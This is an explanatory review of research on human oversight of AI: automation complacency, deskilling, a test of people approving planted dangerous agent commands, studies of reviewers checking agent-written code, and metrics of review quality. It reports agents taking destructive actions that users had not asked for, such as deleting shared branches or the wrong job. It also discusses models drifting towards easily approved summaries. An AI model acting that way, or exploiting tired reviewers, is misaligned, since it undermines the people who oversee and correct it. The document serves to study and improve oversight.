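The reviewer who trusted the figure on page 9 might have avoided the mistake by writing the summary themselves. Anyone who compiles ridership figures by hand sees separate numbers for the airport route and the whole company, and will probably remember that they differ. When an AI system writes the summary, the reviewer may not learn this, though an hour with the report would be enough. But a reviewer who hasn't compiled figures for two years may also have become worse at reading such tables, and studying one report won't restore that skill.

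### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described both losses in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to and leave the operator to do the rest, watch the machine, and take over if it fails. This removes the easy parts of the work, which gave the operator practice for the hard parts.

Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only been monitoring a process may perform like a beginner, because physical skills fade without use. When moving a process to a new level, a practiced operator makes few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. A monitoring operator also takes over when something has probably gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

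Knowledge of how a plant behaves fades too. People build it by acting and seeing what happens, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. In manually controlled plants, some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has no such preparation.

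Bainbridge also noted that a company may install a computer because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether its decisions are right. She called this an impossible task. That is too pessimistic for much AI review, since a clerk who could never write 500 summaries a day can still compare one percentage with a table. Her view fits better when a programmer has to judge an unfamiliar algorithm that they could not have designed.

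Her paper argues from other people's studies, so it does not establish how large these losses are. It concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may require the most investment in training the people who watch them. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a similar "automation conundrum", in which more reliable systems leave people less aware of what is happening and less able to take over.

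### Experiments on taking over

Psychologists call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. It includes noticing the relevant facts, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. In 1995, the engineer Mica Endsley and a colleague used a navigation task to test how an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, affects situation awareness. When the system failed, people with lower awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively working out decisions to passively receiving them.

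Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, divided control more finely, into ten levels of automation. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes drifting towards the centre of a screen. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the task required planning. The levels differed in whether the student, the computer or both monitored the screen, thought of options, chose one and carried it out. In some trials the automation cut out three times, leaving the student in manual control for a minute. In others the researchers froze the screen and asked the student what was going on.

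While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when they made the plan and the computer helped carry it out. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) apparently describes the same experiment. It reports that students recovered less well from automation failures when they had no part in carrying out the plan. But awareness was higher when the computer chose between the options, so handing over a decision doesn't always leave people less aware. Students who no longer had to choose may have had more attention left for the screen.

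Single experiments of this kind are small and often disagree. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means "degree of automation"), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarise a 2014 meta-analysis, by three of them and another colleague, of 18 such experiments. The meta-analysis found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

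As the degree of automation increased, performance tended to improve in routine operation and worsen after a failure. The average rank correlations were 0.51 in routine operation and −0.34 after a failure, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlations measure how consistently performance rose or fell, but not by how much. Only nine of the experiments measured recovery from a failure.

The harm appeared to be greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In experiments that included this shift, the correlation after a failure was about −0.90. If that holds for AI, a coding agent that writes a whole change should leave its reviewer worse prepared than a tool that highlights suspicious lines. But the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, because the others that included the shift did not measure recovery.

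Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear power crews in a full-scale simulator, using computerised procedures that gave varying amounts of help. Crews had better situation awareness with more automation, and their performance after a failure did not suffer as the lumberjack effect predicts. In a response to a critic, they argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one may not predict behaviour in the other.

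Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant failed but the computerised procedures never did, and that a working aid might well help a crew deal with a failed valve. They also object that the awareness test covered which readings were important, not their values, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference.

Their point about the valve is a strong one for AI review, where the reviewer's main job is to catch the aid's own mistakes. The nuclear study provides little evidence about catching such mistakes. However, Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis had few studies of real operators in complex settings, and they regard the question as open.

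A reviewer usually has more time than the people in these experiments, who had to take over within seconds. Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. A programmer who has lost track of a project can reject the agent's change or spend the afternoon reading the code.

That time costs money, however. In the earlier example of a $5 check for a $1,000 error, the break-even error rate was 0.625%, and checking was worth its cost only above that rate. If the reviewer needs another 20 minutes to work out how the code fits together, the check costs $25 and the break-even rate rises to about 3.1%. If the reviewer understands the code but has lost skill and catches 40% of errors instead of 80%, the check still costs $5 but the break-even rate doubles to 1.25%.

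### Skill lost over months

The best-known evidence of people losing a skill after AI is introduced comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four clinics in Poland that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. The clinics then used the tool for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

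The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (of 648).

A hit rate can't be calculated from this figure because nobody knows how many of the patients had an adenoma. If 40% had one in both periods, the doctors went from finding an adenoma in 71% of those patients to 56%. But if the share of patients with an adenoma fell from 40% to about 32%, the same figures would appear without any loss of skill. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but the study was observational and could not rule out others.

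Workload may also explain some of the fall, since the clinics did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, and doctors may have been tired or hurried. In the later examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of cases, still below the earlier unaided rate. Such tools usually raise detection, so something else may have changed at the clinics, or the doctors' own searching may have got so much worse that the tool only partly made up for it.

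Three months is a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of colonoscopies to forget how to do them, so the doctors may instead have got used to the tool drawing a box around each polyp and begun to search less actively. If so, they might recover after a few weeks without the tool, but the study did not test this.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides better controlled evidence, though it concerns learning a skill rather than losing one. In the study, 52 mostly junior software engineers completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, the part of the quiz closest to reviewing. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

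Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who mostly delegated the work to it averaged under 40%, while those who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, averaged 65% or more. These groups were small, and the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and results from an hour with a new library may not hold over a year at work.

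An earlier experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, *Studying the Effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners in Introductory Programming* (2023), had a more encouraging result. They taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 and let half of them use an AI code generator. After each code-writing task, everyone had to modify some code by hand. Beginners with the generator did no worse on these modifications, and a week later they scored slightly, but not significantly, higher on a test without it. The modification tasks may explain why the results differ from Shen and Tamkin's, because they made the children work with the code they had just been given.

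### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and go further. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that overseeing an agent wears away the abilities needed to oversee it.

Mitchell and colleagues begin their argument with the reviewer's workload. The person supervising an agent usually also wants the task finished, and has to follow long reasoning traces, tool calls and changing plans that arrive faster than anyone can read them. Reviewers get tired of approving and start taking shortcuts. This part of the argument has direct evidence from AI agents. In research the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and became "cognitively distant from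 the code they must review".

The next step in the argument is that people who use AI for long enough lose skill and critical judgement. Some data support this, but they are mostly about using AI rather than overseeing it. The Polish doctors and the junior engineers had less practice than people who did the work by hand. To show that overseeing itself erodes skill and judgement, a study would have to compare people who check an AI system's work with people who use it without checking. If anything, Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that people who question the output keep more of their understanding.

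Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found less connectivity between brain regions in people writing essays with an LLM. People who do less of a task probably show less brain activity related to it, so the finding alone is weak evidence of a lasting loss.

They rely mainly on aviation and process control research for the claim that someone who has lost awareness will fail when it matters. The analogy is reasonable for a person supervising an agent as it moves files or sends payments, but weaker for someone reviewing a finished pull request, who isn't supervising anything in real time.

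The last step is a feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a confident, easily skimmed summary, the developer treats the approval as a sign of success, and training makes later models produce more such summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking. The loop is plausible because studies have found that people prefer models that agree with them, but Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and do not report anyone observing the whole loop. They also note that developers are moving towards feedback from AI instead of people. That shift would weaken the loop, since careless approvals can only affect a model if its developers train on them.

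They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The speed of change does make adapting harder, but it also makes confident predictions of decline less justified, because most studies of skill loss involve older tools than the ones people now supervise.

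### When reviewing without doing may be enough

Checking work may not require the skill to produce it. Many people can tell that a chair wobbles without being able to build one, and checking the bus company's 18% takes a table and some division. In Kaufman and Murali's study, the more experienced programmers judged AI-written assertions no better than the others did. Bainbridge held that a person monitoring a system must know what correct behaviour looks like, and she thought special training or displays could supply this knowledge. Errors that depend on how a large program fits together are a harder case for this view, because the people who know what correct behaviour looks like are often the ones who built the program.

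Reviewers may also learn from what they read. A junior programmer who sees 30 well-written changes a week might pick up techniques they would have taken years to discover alone, if they read closely enough to notice them.

The time saved could also improve checking if reviewers use it for harder checks. Bainbridge describes a study in which pilots planned in more depth during aircraft emergencies when an autopilot was flying, presumably because they could think about other things. But pilots with an autopilot planned in less depth in abnormal environmental conditions, perhaps because they left the problem to it.

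A company could find out which account fits its reviewers. It might randomly assign some programmers to review an agent's code for a year, and others to keep writing part of the code by hand. Before and after, both groups would write a small program without AI and review code containing known errors, some of it from their own project and some from a project nobody had seen. The accounts predict different changes in the group that only reviews:

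| Account | Writing without AI | Hit rate on own project | Hit rate on unfamiliar project |
|---|---|---|---|
| They lose track of the project | Steady | Falls, but recovers after a briefing | Steady |
| They lose general skill | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Reviewing doesn't need writing skill | Falls | Steady | Steady |
| They learn from good code | Steady or rises | Rises | Rises |

The company would also need false alarm rates, to rule out the possibility that reviewers had merely become more suspicious. If reviewers improved because they had more time, the gain should disappear when the company raised their quota.

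The result might also depend on who took part. Programmers who learned before coding agents existed have years of practice, like Bainbridge's former manual operators, so a year of reviewing might do them little harm. A new graduate who spent the same year reviewing would not have that practice.

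## How well people check the work of AI agents

Most studies of people checking AI agents concern programming. Two experiments from 2026 used planted errors to measure hit rates, one with people approving commands and the other with people checking finished code. Studies of developers at work can't measure a hit rate, but they show how reviewing changes when agents produce more than people have time to read.

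### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic reported the first experiment in August, when it announced the switch to automated approval in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

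The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a hit rate of 13.6%. Those who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time. The automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands both the testers and the classifier blocked, and the rest of the table can be calculated from that number.

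| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If they had been equally likely to catch every command, they would have caught about 16 of these, so these commands were probably harder for people to catch too. Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

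This calculation assumes testers would behave the same way with a classifier in place. They might do better with fewer prompts to answer, or worse if they assumed the classifier had already removed anything dangerous.

### From paid testers to ordinary users

Ordinary users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. The figure was 93% in March, when Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) described the problem as "approval fatigue". Newer models may propose fewer commands worth refusing, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that people have become less careful.

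By June, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. The remaining prompts should include a higher share of unusual commands, yet people still approve nearly all of them.

The 13.6% could be too low for these users. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and if they thought the project was disposable, they had little reason to stop a command that would delete it.

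In other ways the test was easy. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real dangerous commands can look reasonable. Anthropic gives examples from its incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server when the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name.

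A user who glances at either command might see nothing wrong. But a user who reads it knows which job is theirs, while the classifier has to infer that from the conversation. The six commands that only testers caught may therefore understate how much an attentive user can add in such cases.

The experiment also lacked a baseline. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the commands the testers would have recognised as dangerous if asked directly, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from inattention. It doesn't report the testers' false alarm rate either, so some of the refusals may have been indiscriminate.

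The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. Testers who click through quickly answer more prompts in a session, so they may have been more common among those who saw the command late.

Anthropic was also arguing for a product change. The programmer Willison recalls that one of two Anthropic staff he interviewed in public the month before said the main risks were already "far lower than the average human reviewer" and promised data within weeks. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss on those grounds. Still, a classifier will do best on the kinds of command its designers anticipated, and an earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions.

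Data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and people working on important systems may have kept approving actions by hand because their work was riskier.

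In March, Anthropic called the classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The August experiment is consistent with this because it measured how people typically review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That will help only if they read the prompts for those changes much more carefully than the testers read theirs. This is plausible when the danger is obvious, but the experiment didn't test it.

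### Where a check of finished code fails

Approving a command takes a second or two, and many of the testers may not have read the commands they approved. Dissanayake and colleagues studied people who did try to check. Their 36 participants, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate, each completed six short programming tasks with an agent that wrote code directly into their file.

The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had an obvious fault that made the supplied checks fail, and in another two it had a silent defect that the checks did not detect. Participants could not submit their work until it passed the checks, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

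One task was to work out what each member of an organisation owed after charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. But anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a total other than zero.

Of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result, participants did some checking beyond the supplied checks in 65. In 40, they examined a risk related to what the code was supposed to do. In 35, they produced evidence that revealed the defect, and in 30 they recognised it. They fixed 26 of those 30, plus two more that they reached by other routes, for a total of 28, or 39%. The 71 tasks therefore ended as follows:

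| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Examined a plausible risk, but found no sign of the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a relevant check | 26 |
| Fixed it by another route | 2 |

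In 23 of the 43 cases where participants left a defect in place, they had checked the code without testing any specific way it might be wrong. Some, for instance, reran an example or asked the agent to "check" its work. When participants examined a relevant risk, they fixed the defect in 26 of 40 tasks.

The researchers inferred these stages from participants' messages, test runs and edits. Someone who read the code with a specific worry in mind, but didn't type a question or run a test, could look as if they had checked only in a general way, so the count of 23 may be somewhat too high.

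The overall rate also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund defect, but only one fixed a defect in a timetable program. The program merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended, because the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

### Confidence, skill and earlier failures

In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would have caught few of these errors. One participant "assumed the solution was correct" because both the test cases and the supplied checks had passed.

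More skilled programmers fixed more of their silent defects. On average, self-described beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although only six people were beginners and seven were advanced. Kaufman and Murali found no such relationship when programmers judged AI-written assertions. Designing a test that exposes a fault may require more skill than judging a single line.

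Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This may be because people learn to check by finding out about their mistakes, and someone who misses a silent defect at work may never find out.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they recognised more of the defects. One said that the results "made me think there might be a trap". People in ordinary work rarely get such a clear warning.

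A visible failure seemed to have a briefer effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people check more closely and that a single success can undo this.

However, the 11 tasks came from only six people. If their scrutiny had merely returned to normal, they should have fixed about 39%, the rate participants managed before any visible failure. They fixed only 9%, so chance probably accounts for some of the difference.

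The experiment doesn't give a hit rate for ordinary work. Four of the six tasks began with faulty code, and participants wore smart glasses that recorded where they looked, so they had more reason than usual to be suspicious and attentive. But they were working on short exercises that nobody would use, and one said, "For a high-stakes task, I would check more."

### How developers say they check agents

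For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 experienced developers how they oversee agents on professional work. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before giving an agent a task, planning the work with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result.

They put a lot of effort into planning but rarely watched the agent work. Most gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, so they could wait for the result. This may help explain why Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Some may think their judgement matters when reviewing the plan and see permission requests as a formality. If so, they are more engaged than the approval rate for those requests suggests, but they could still miss a dangerous command that wasn't in the plan.

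The developers used four shortcuts when reviewing results. They relied on the agent's plan, relied on passing tests, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer had released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if their outputs agreed, though two agents can easily make the same mistake.

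Passing tests also misled participants in the Dissanayake experiment. Relying on tests is a sensible shortcut when they are good, and one developer argued that people should review the tests instead of the code. But if the agent writes both, it can make the same mistake about a requirement in each.

The developers didn't use the shortcuts all the time. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. These choices roughly match the calculation of whether a check is worth the effort. But that calculation left out the extra review that follows a rejection. After an agent fixes one problem, the developer has to review everything again in case the agent changed something else, which is a reason to accept code that is nearly right.

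These findings are self-reported, and 12 of the 17 people interviewed worked for the same company as the researchers. The interviews also took place in July and August 2025. Agents can now work alone for hours, so developers who wait until the end to review the work may have much more to check.

Checking can be tiring even when AI makes the rest of the job easier. According to CHI 2026 map's review of *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu, Pan and Zhang had 60 people do three Python tasks using either no AI or one of three interfaces to the same model. AI reduced workload and improved speed and accuracy. The researchers also measured the work of checking and repair, using signs such as failed runs, pauses and rewritten code, and found that it partly explained why people became more stressed and tired from one task to the next.

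*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help increased workload when people were trying to understand code. They still had to understand the code, and also had to manage the AI and compare its explanation with their own. Fan and colleagues' result may differ because of the type of task, since AI can save a lot of effort in writing code but less in understanding it. Neither finding shows that tired people miss more errors.

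Developers aren't necessarily reviewing more than they used to, either. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) reports surveys in which developers described moving from writing code to supervising AI. Their answers indicated a change in the balance between creating and verifying rather than an increase in reviewing.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines records from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

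The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but its human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The shares, combined with the growth in volume, show roughly what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to produce.

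| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

In total, people therefore commented on more pull requests, but not nearly enough to keep up. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval isn't necessarily careless, but reviewers had less time for each one and more code to read, as the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

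Human review became thinner across the company, but reviewers did not give AI-written code less attention than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to receive a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion.

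Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how many comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code in AI research repositories. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for the rest. Longer code could explain some of the fall, since a reviewer who raises the same number of concerns will write fewer comments per line.

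AI-assisted pull requests in these projects were also less likely to get a human review, typically by about eight percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific contributors probably caused it.

When people do review AI-written code, they may go through more rounds than they do for human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues, who analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds. A study by He and colleagues found no such difference. More rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code needed more correction.

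### What reverts can and cannot show

At the company that He and colleagues studied, there was a slight fall in the share of pull requests that were reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, usually because it caused a problem. One would expect more reverts if thinner reviewing had let many more bad changes through.

This is decent evidence against a sudden, large increase in serious, obvious failures, but it doesn't show that human reviewers were as good as before. The automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, or the AI tools may have made fewer errors. Human reviewers may also never have caught many of the errors that lead to reverts.

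The revert rate can hold steady even when the share of errors that get through review changes. A faulty change is reverted only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to that change, and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty. If reviewers catch 30 of them, and people later notice and undo half of the remaining 20, there are ten reverts. If reviewers catch only 20, and people later notice and undo a third of the remaining 30, there are still ten reverts.

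People might well undo a smaller share of changes once AI tools make repairs easy. They may also notice fewer faults if they read less of the code. According to estimates by He and colleagues, the level of AI use typical of April 2026 was associated with a 2.6-fold rise in bug-fix pull requests per developer, compared with a 1.8-fold rise in all pull requests. Some of the extra fixes may have repaired faults in new AI-written code, but the records don't show whether the faults were new or old. In another check, developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes within two weeks with a bug fix than with a new feature.

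Growth in output also makes the revert rate look lower than it is. If faults take two months to surface, this month's reverts undo changes from two months ago, but the rate divides them by this month's larger number of changes. At a growth rate of 9% a month, roughly this company's pace, a true revert rate of 2% would appear as about 1.7%. Some silent defects, such as security holes that nobody has exploited, take much longer to surface or never do, and they produce no reverts in the meantime.

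### How the older predictions compare

Complacency research predicted that people who approve commands alongside other work would miss many of the bad ones. Anthropic's testers did worse than that research would suggest. They caught 13.6%, compared with 33% for the constant-reliability group in the 1993 flight experiment. But Anthropic had no group whose only task was to review commands, so its experiment can't show that competing work was the cause.

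Complacency, in the sense of too little monitoring, explains less of the results in the Dissanayake experiment. Participants relied entirely on the supplied checks in only six of the 43 failures. In most of the other failures, they spent effort on checks that could not reveal the defect.

As expected from the vigilance experiments, Anthropic's testers caught the command less often when it came later in the session. Their hit rate fell by about 70%, compared with a drop of about a quarter in two of the early vigilance laboratories. But even when the command came early, testers missed it 83% of the time, so tiredness during the session can't explain most of the misses. Testers may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, or may not have cared what happened to the test project.

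Testers may also have missed dangerous commands partly because the commands were rare, since each tester saw only one. Rarity can't explain why Dissanayake's participants missed silent defects, because a third of their tasks contained one. If silent defects are much rarer in ordinary work, research on rare targets predicts that reviewers would catch a smaller share of them there, at least if the reviewers get feedback.

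Some participants and developers accepted passing tests as evidence that the code worked instead of looking for evidence of their own, which is consistent with automation bias. But neither experiment compared AI-written code with the same code from a human author, so the cause could be trust in tests rather than trust in AI. The company's records show no sign that reviewers were more lenient towards AI-written code, but those records measure only the attention reviewers gave the code and not whether they trusted it.

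The out-of-the-loop problem has the least evidence. In Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, one developer said that not having written the code made even a font-size change take "quite a bit of time". Skilled participants also fixed more silent defects, which suggests that reviewers who lost skill would fix fewer. But none of these studies measured the same reviewers' hit rates before and after months of delegating work to an agent.

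In the older experiments, each participant had a fixed monitoring job, and researchers measured how well they did it. At the company studied by He and colleagues, managers could change the job. Late in the study period, the company began approving some pull requests after AI review alone, so no human could catch the errors in them.

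## Measuring review quality from logs and planted errors

A company can't tell from approval records how many errors its reviewers catch, so it can't use those records to judge whether it would lose anything by dropping human review. If 1% of outputs are faulty, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, only one percentage point less than a reviewer who approves everything without reading it.

An approval rate can still identify a reviewer who approves everything, if the reviewer has handled enough outputs. At an error rate of 1%, about 37% of batches of 100 outputs contain no errors, so approving 100 in a row is only weak evidence of poor review. The chance that 1,000 outputs contain no errors is about 1 in 23,000, so someone who has approved 1,000 in a row has almost certainly let errors through. But a reviewer who catches only a tenth of the errors will often reject at least one of the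 1,000 outputs, and this test would then miss them.

### What a log can record

Review time is the easiest measure to add. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 600-word report takes two and a half minutes, so a reviewer who approves it after 12 seconds has not read it all. A longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer read the whole report, because someone who takes four minutes may have spent three of them on a phone call.

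Dwell time also ends at the reviewer's first action on the output. Someone who fixes a comma after five seconds and then reads carefully for ten minutes has a dwell time of five seconds. An organisation should therefore also record the time to the final decision, minus any periods when the reviewer had switched to another window.

Review software can also log which sources the reviewer opened, which tests they ran, what they asked the AI system, what they changed and how long they paused. These records reflect actual checking more closely than review time does, but they need interpretation. Rerunning the supplied tests, for example, appears in the log but teaches the programmer nothing new. A pause may mean that the reviewer was thinking hard or had left their desk.

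Edits are easy to count, and logs of them work well for studying how people write. In *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, Crossley, Holmes and colleagues had online workers compose argumentative essays, then had others type out copies of 500 of the better ones. A model that used only the keystroke data distinguished composed essays from copied ones with 99% accuracy. People composing essays paused more before words and sentences, and inserted and deleted more text, than people copying them.

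That method works because composing and copying both produce thousands of keystrokes, but a reviewer who rightly approves a sound report may produce a single click. The edit ratios from the Virginia Tech essays have the same limitation, since they measure how much of the work the student did, and a correct approval needs no edits. Ranking reviewers by these ratios would put someone who needlessly rewords sound paragraphs above someone who checks every figure and changes nothing.

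An edit is good evidence of review quality only when the organisation knows where the error is. A reviewer who changes the bus company's 18% to 8% has caught the error, but one who only softens an adjective in the same sentence has probably read it without noticing the mistake.

### The verification ratio

A more useful calculation compares the evidence a reviewer looked at with the evidence the check required. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, made this comparison for engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. When the system developed a fault, an automated aid usually raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then appeared for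 ten seconds, so the log recorded which readings each student had looked at.

The researchers worked out which readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis. The verification ratio is then

verification ratio = needed items checked / all items needed.

The score is the share of necessary readings that a student opens, from 0 for no checking to 1 for a complete check. A student who opens three of the four necessary readings scores 0.75, and also opening ten irrelevant ones does not change the score.

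Near the end of the session, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Over the first nine faults, which the aid had diagnosed correctly, students who later caught the false diagnosis averaged a ratio of 0.89, and those who missed it averaged 0.49. The ratio could therefore be used to predict, to some extent, who would miss the error before any error had occurred. This is useful because an organisation could calculate the ratio on ordinary outputs without knowing which are faulty. But the analysis covered only 23 students, of whom about six caught the false diagnosis, and around 20% of those who missed it had opened everything they needed.

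In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found the same behavior in a newer version of the simulation. Of 42 students with an aid, 18 followed a false diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every necessary reading. The readings were clear enough, since 13 of 14 students who worked without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. This time, the share of necessary readings opened didn't separate students who caught the error from those who missed it. The average was about 93%, which left little room for differences between students.

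While the aid was right, the students who later caught its error and those who missed it spent about the same time on each reading. When the readings contradicted the aid's diagnosis, the students who caught the error slowed down, and the others kept their usual pace. An average over a month of mostly sound outputs would hide almost all of that difference.

In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a false diagnosis, and asked what they had seen. Five students had accepted the diagnosis after opening all the necessary readings, and four of them couldn't report the readings correctly. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. Only 4 of the 77 students who had caught the error had similar trouble.

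After a few of a reviewer's decisions, an organisation could ask a similar question, such as "What was the total for the year before?" The answer would help identify someone who opens the right page without taking anything in. But asking interrupts work and suggests that the output was a test, so the organisation can't do it often.

The ratio also depends on what counts as needed. As the first experiment went on, students stopped opening some readings that were useful but not essential, while they kept opening nearly all the essential ones. A ratio that counted both kinds as needed would have fallen. This would have looked like growing complacency, even though skipping the nonessential readings was sensible.

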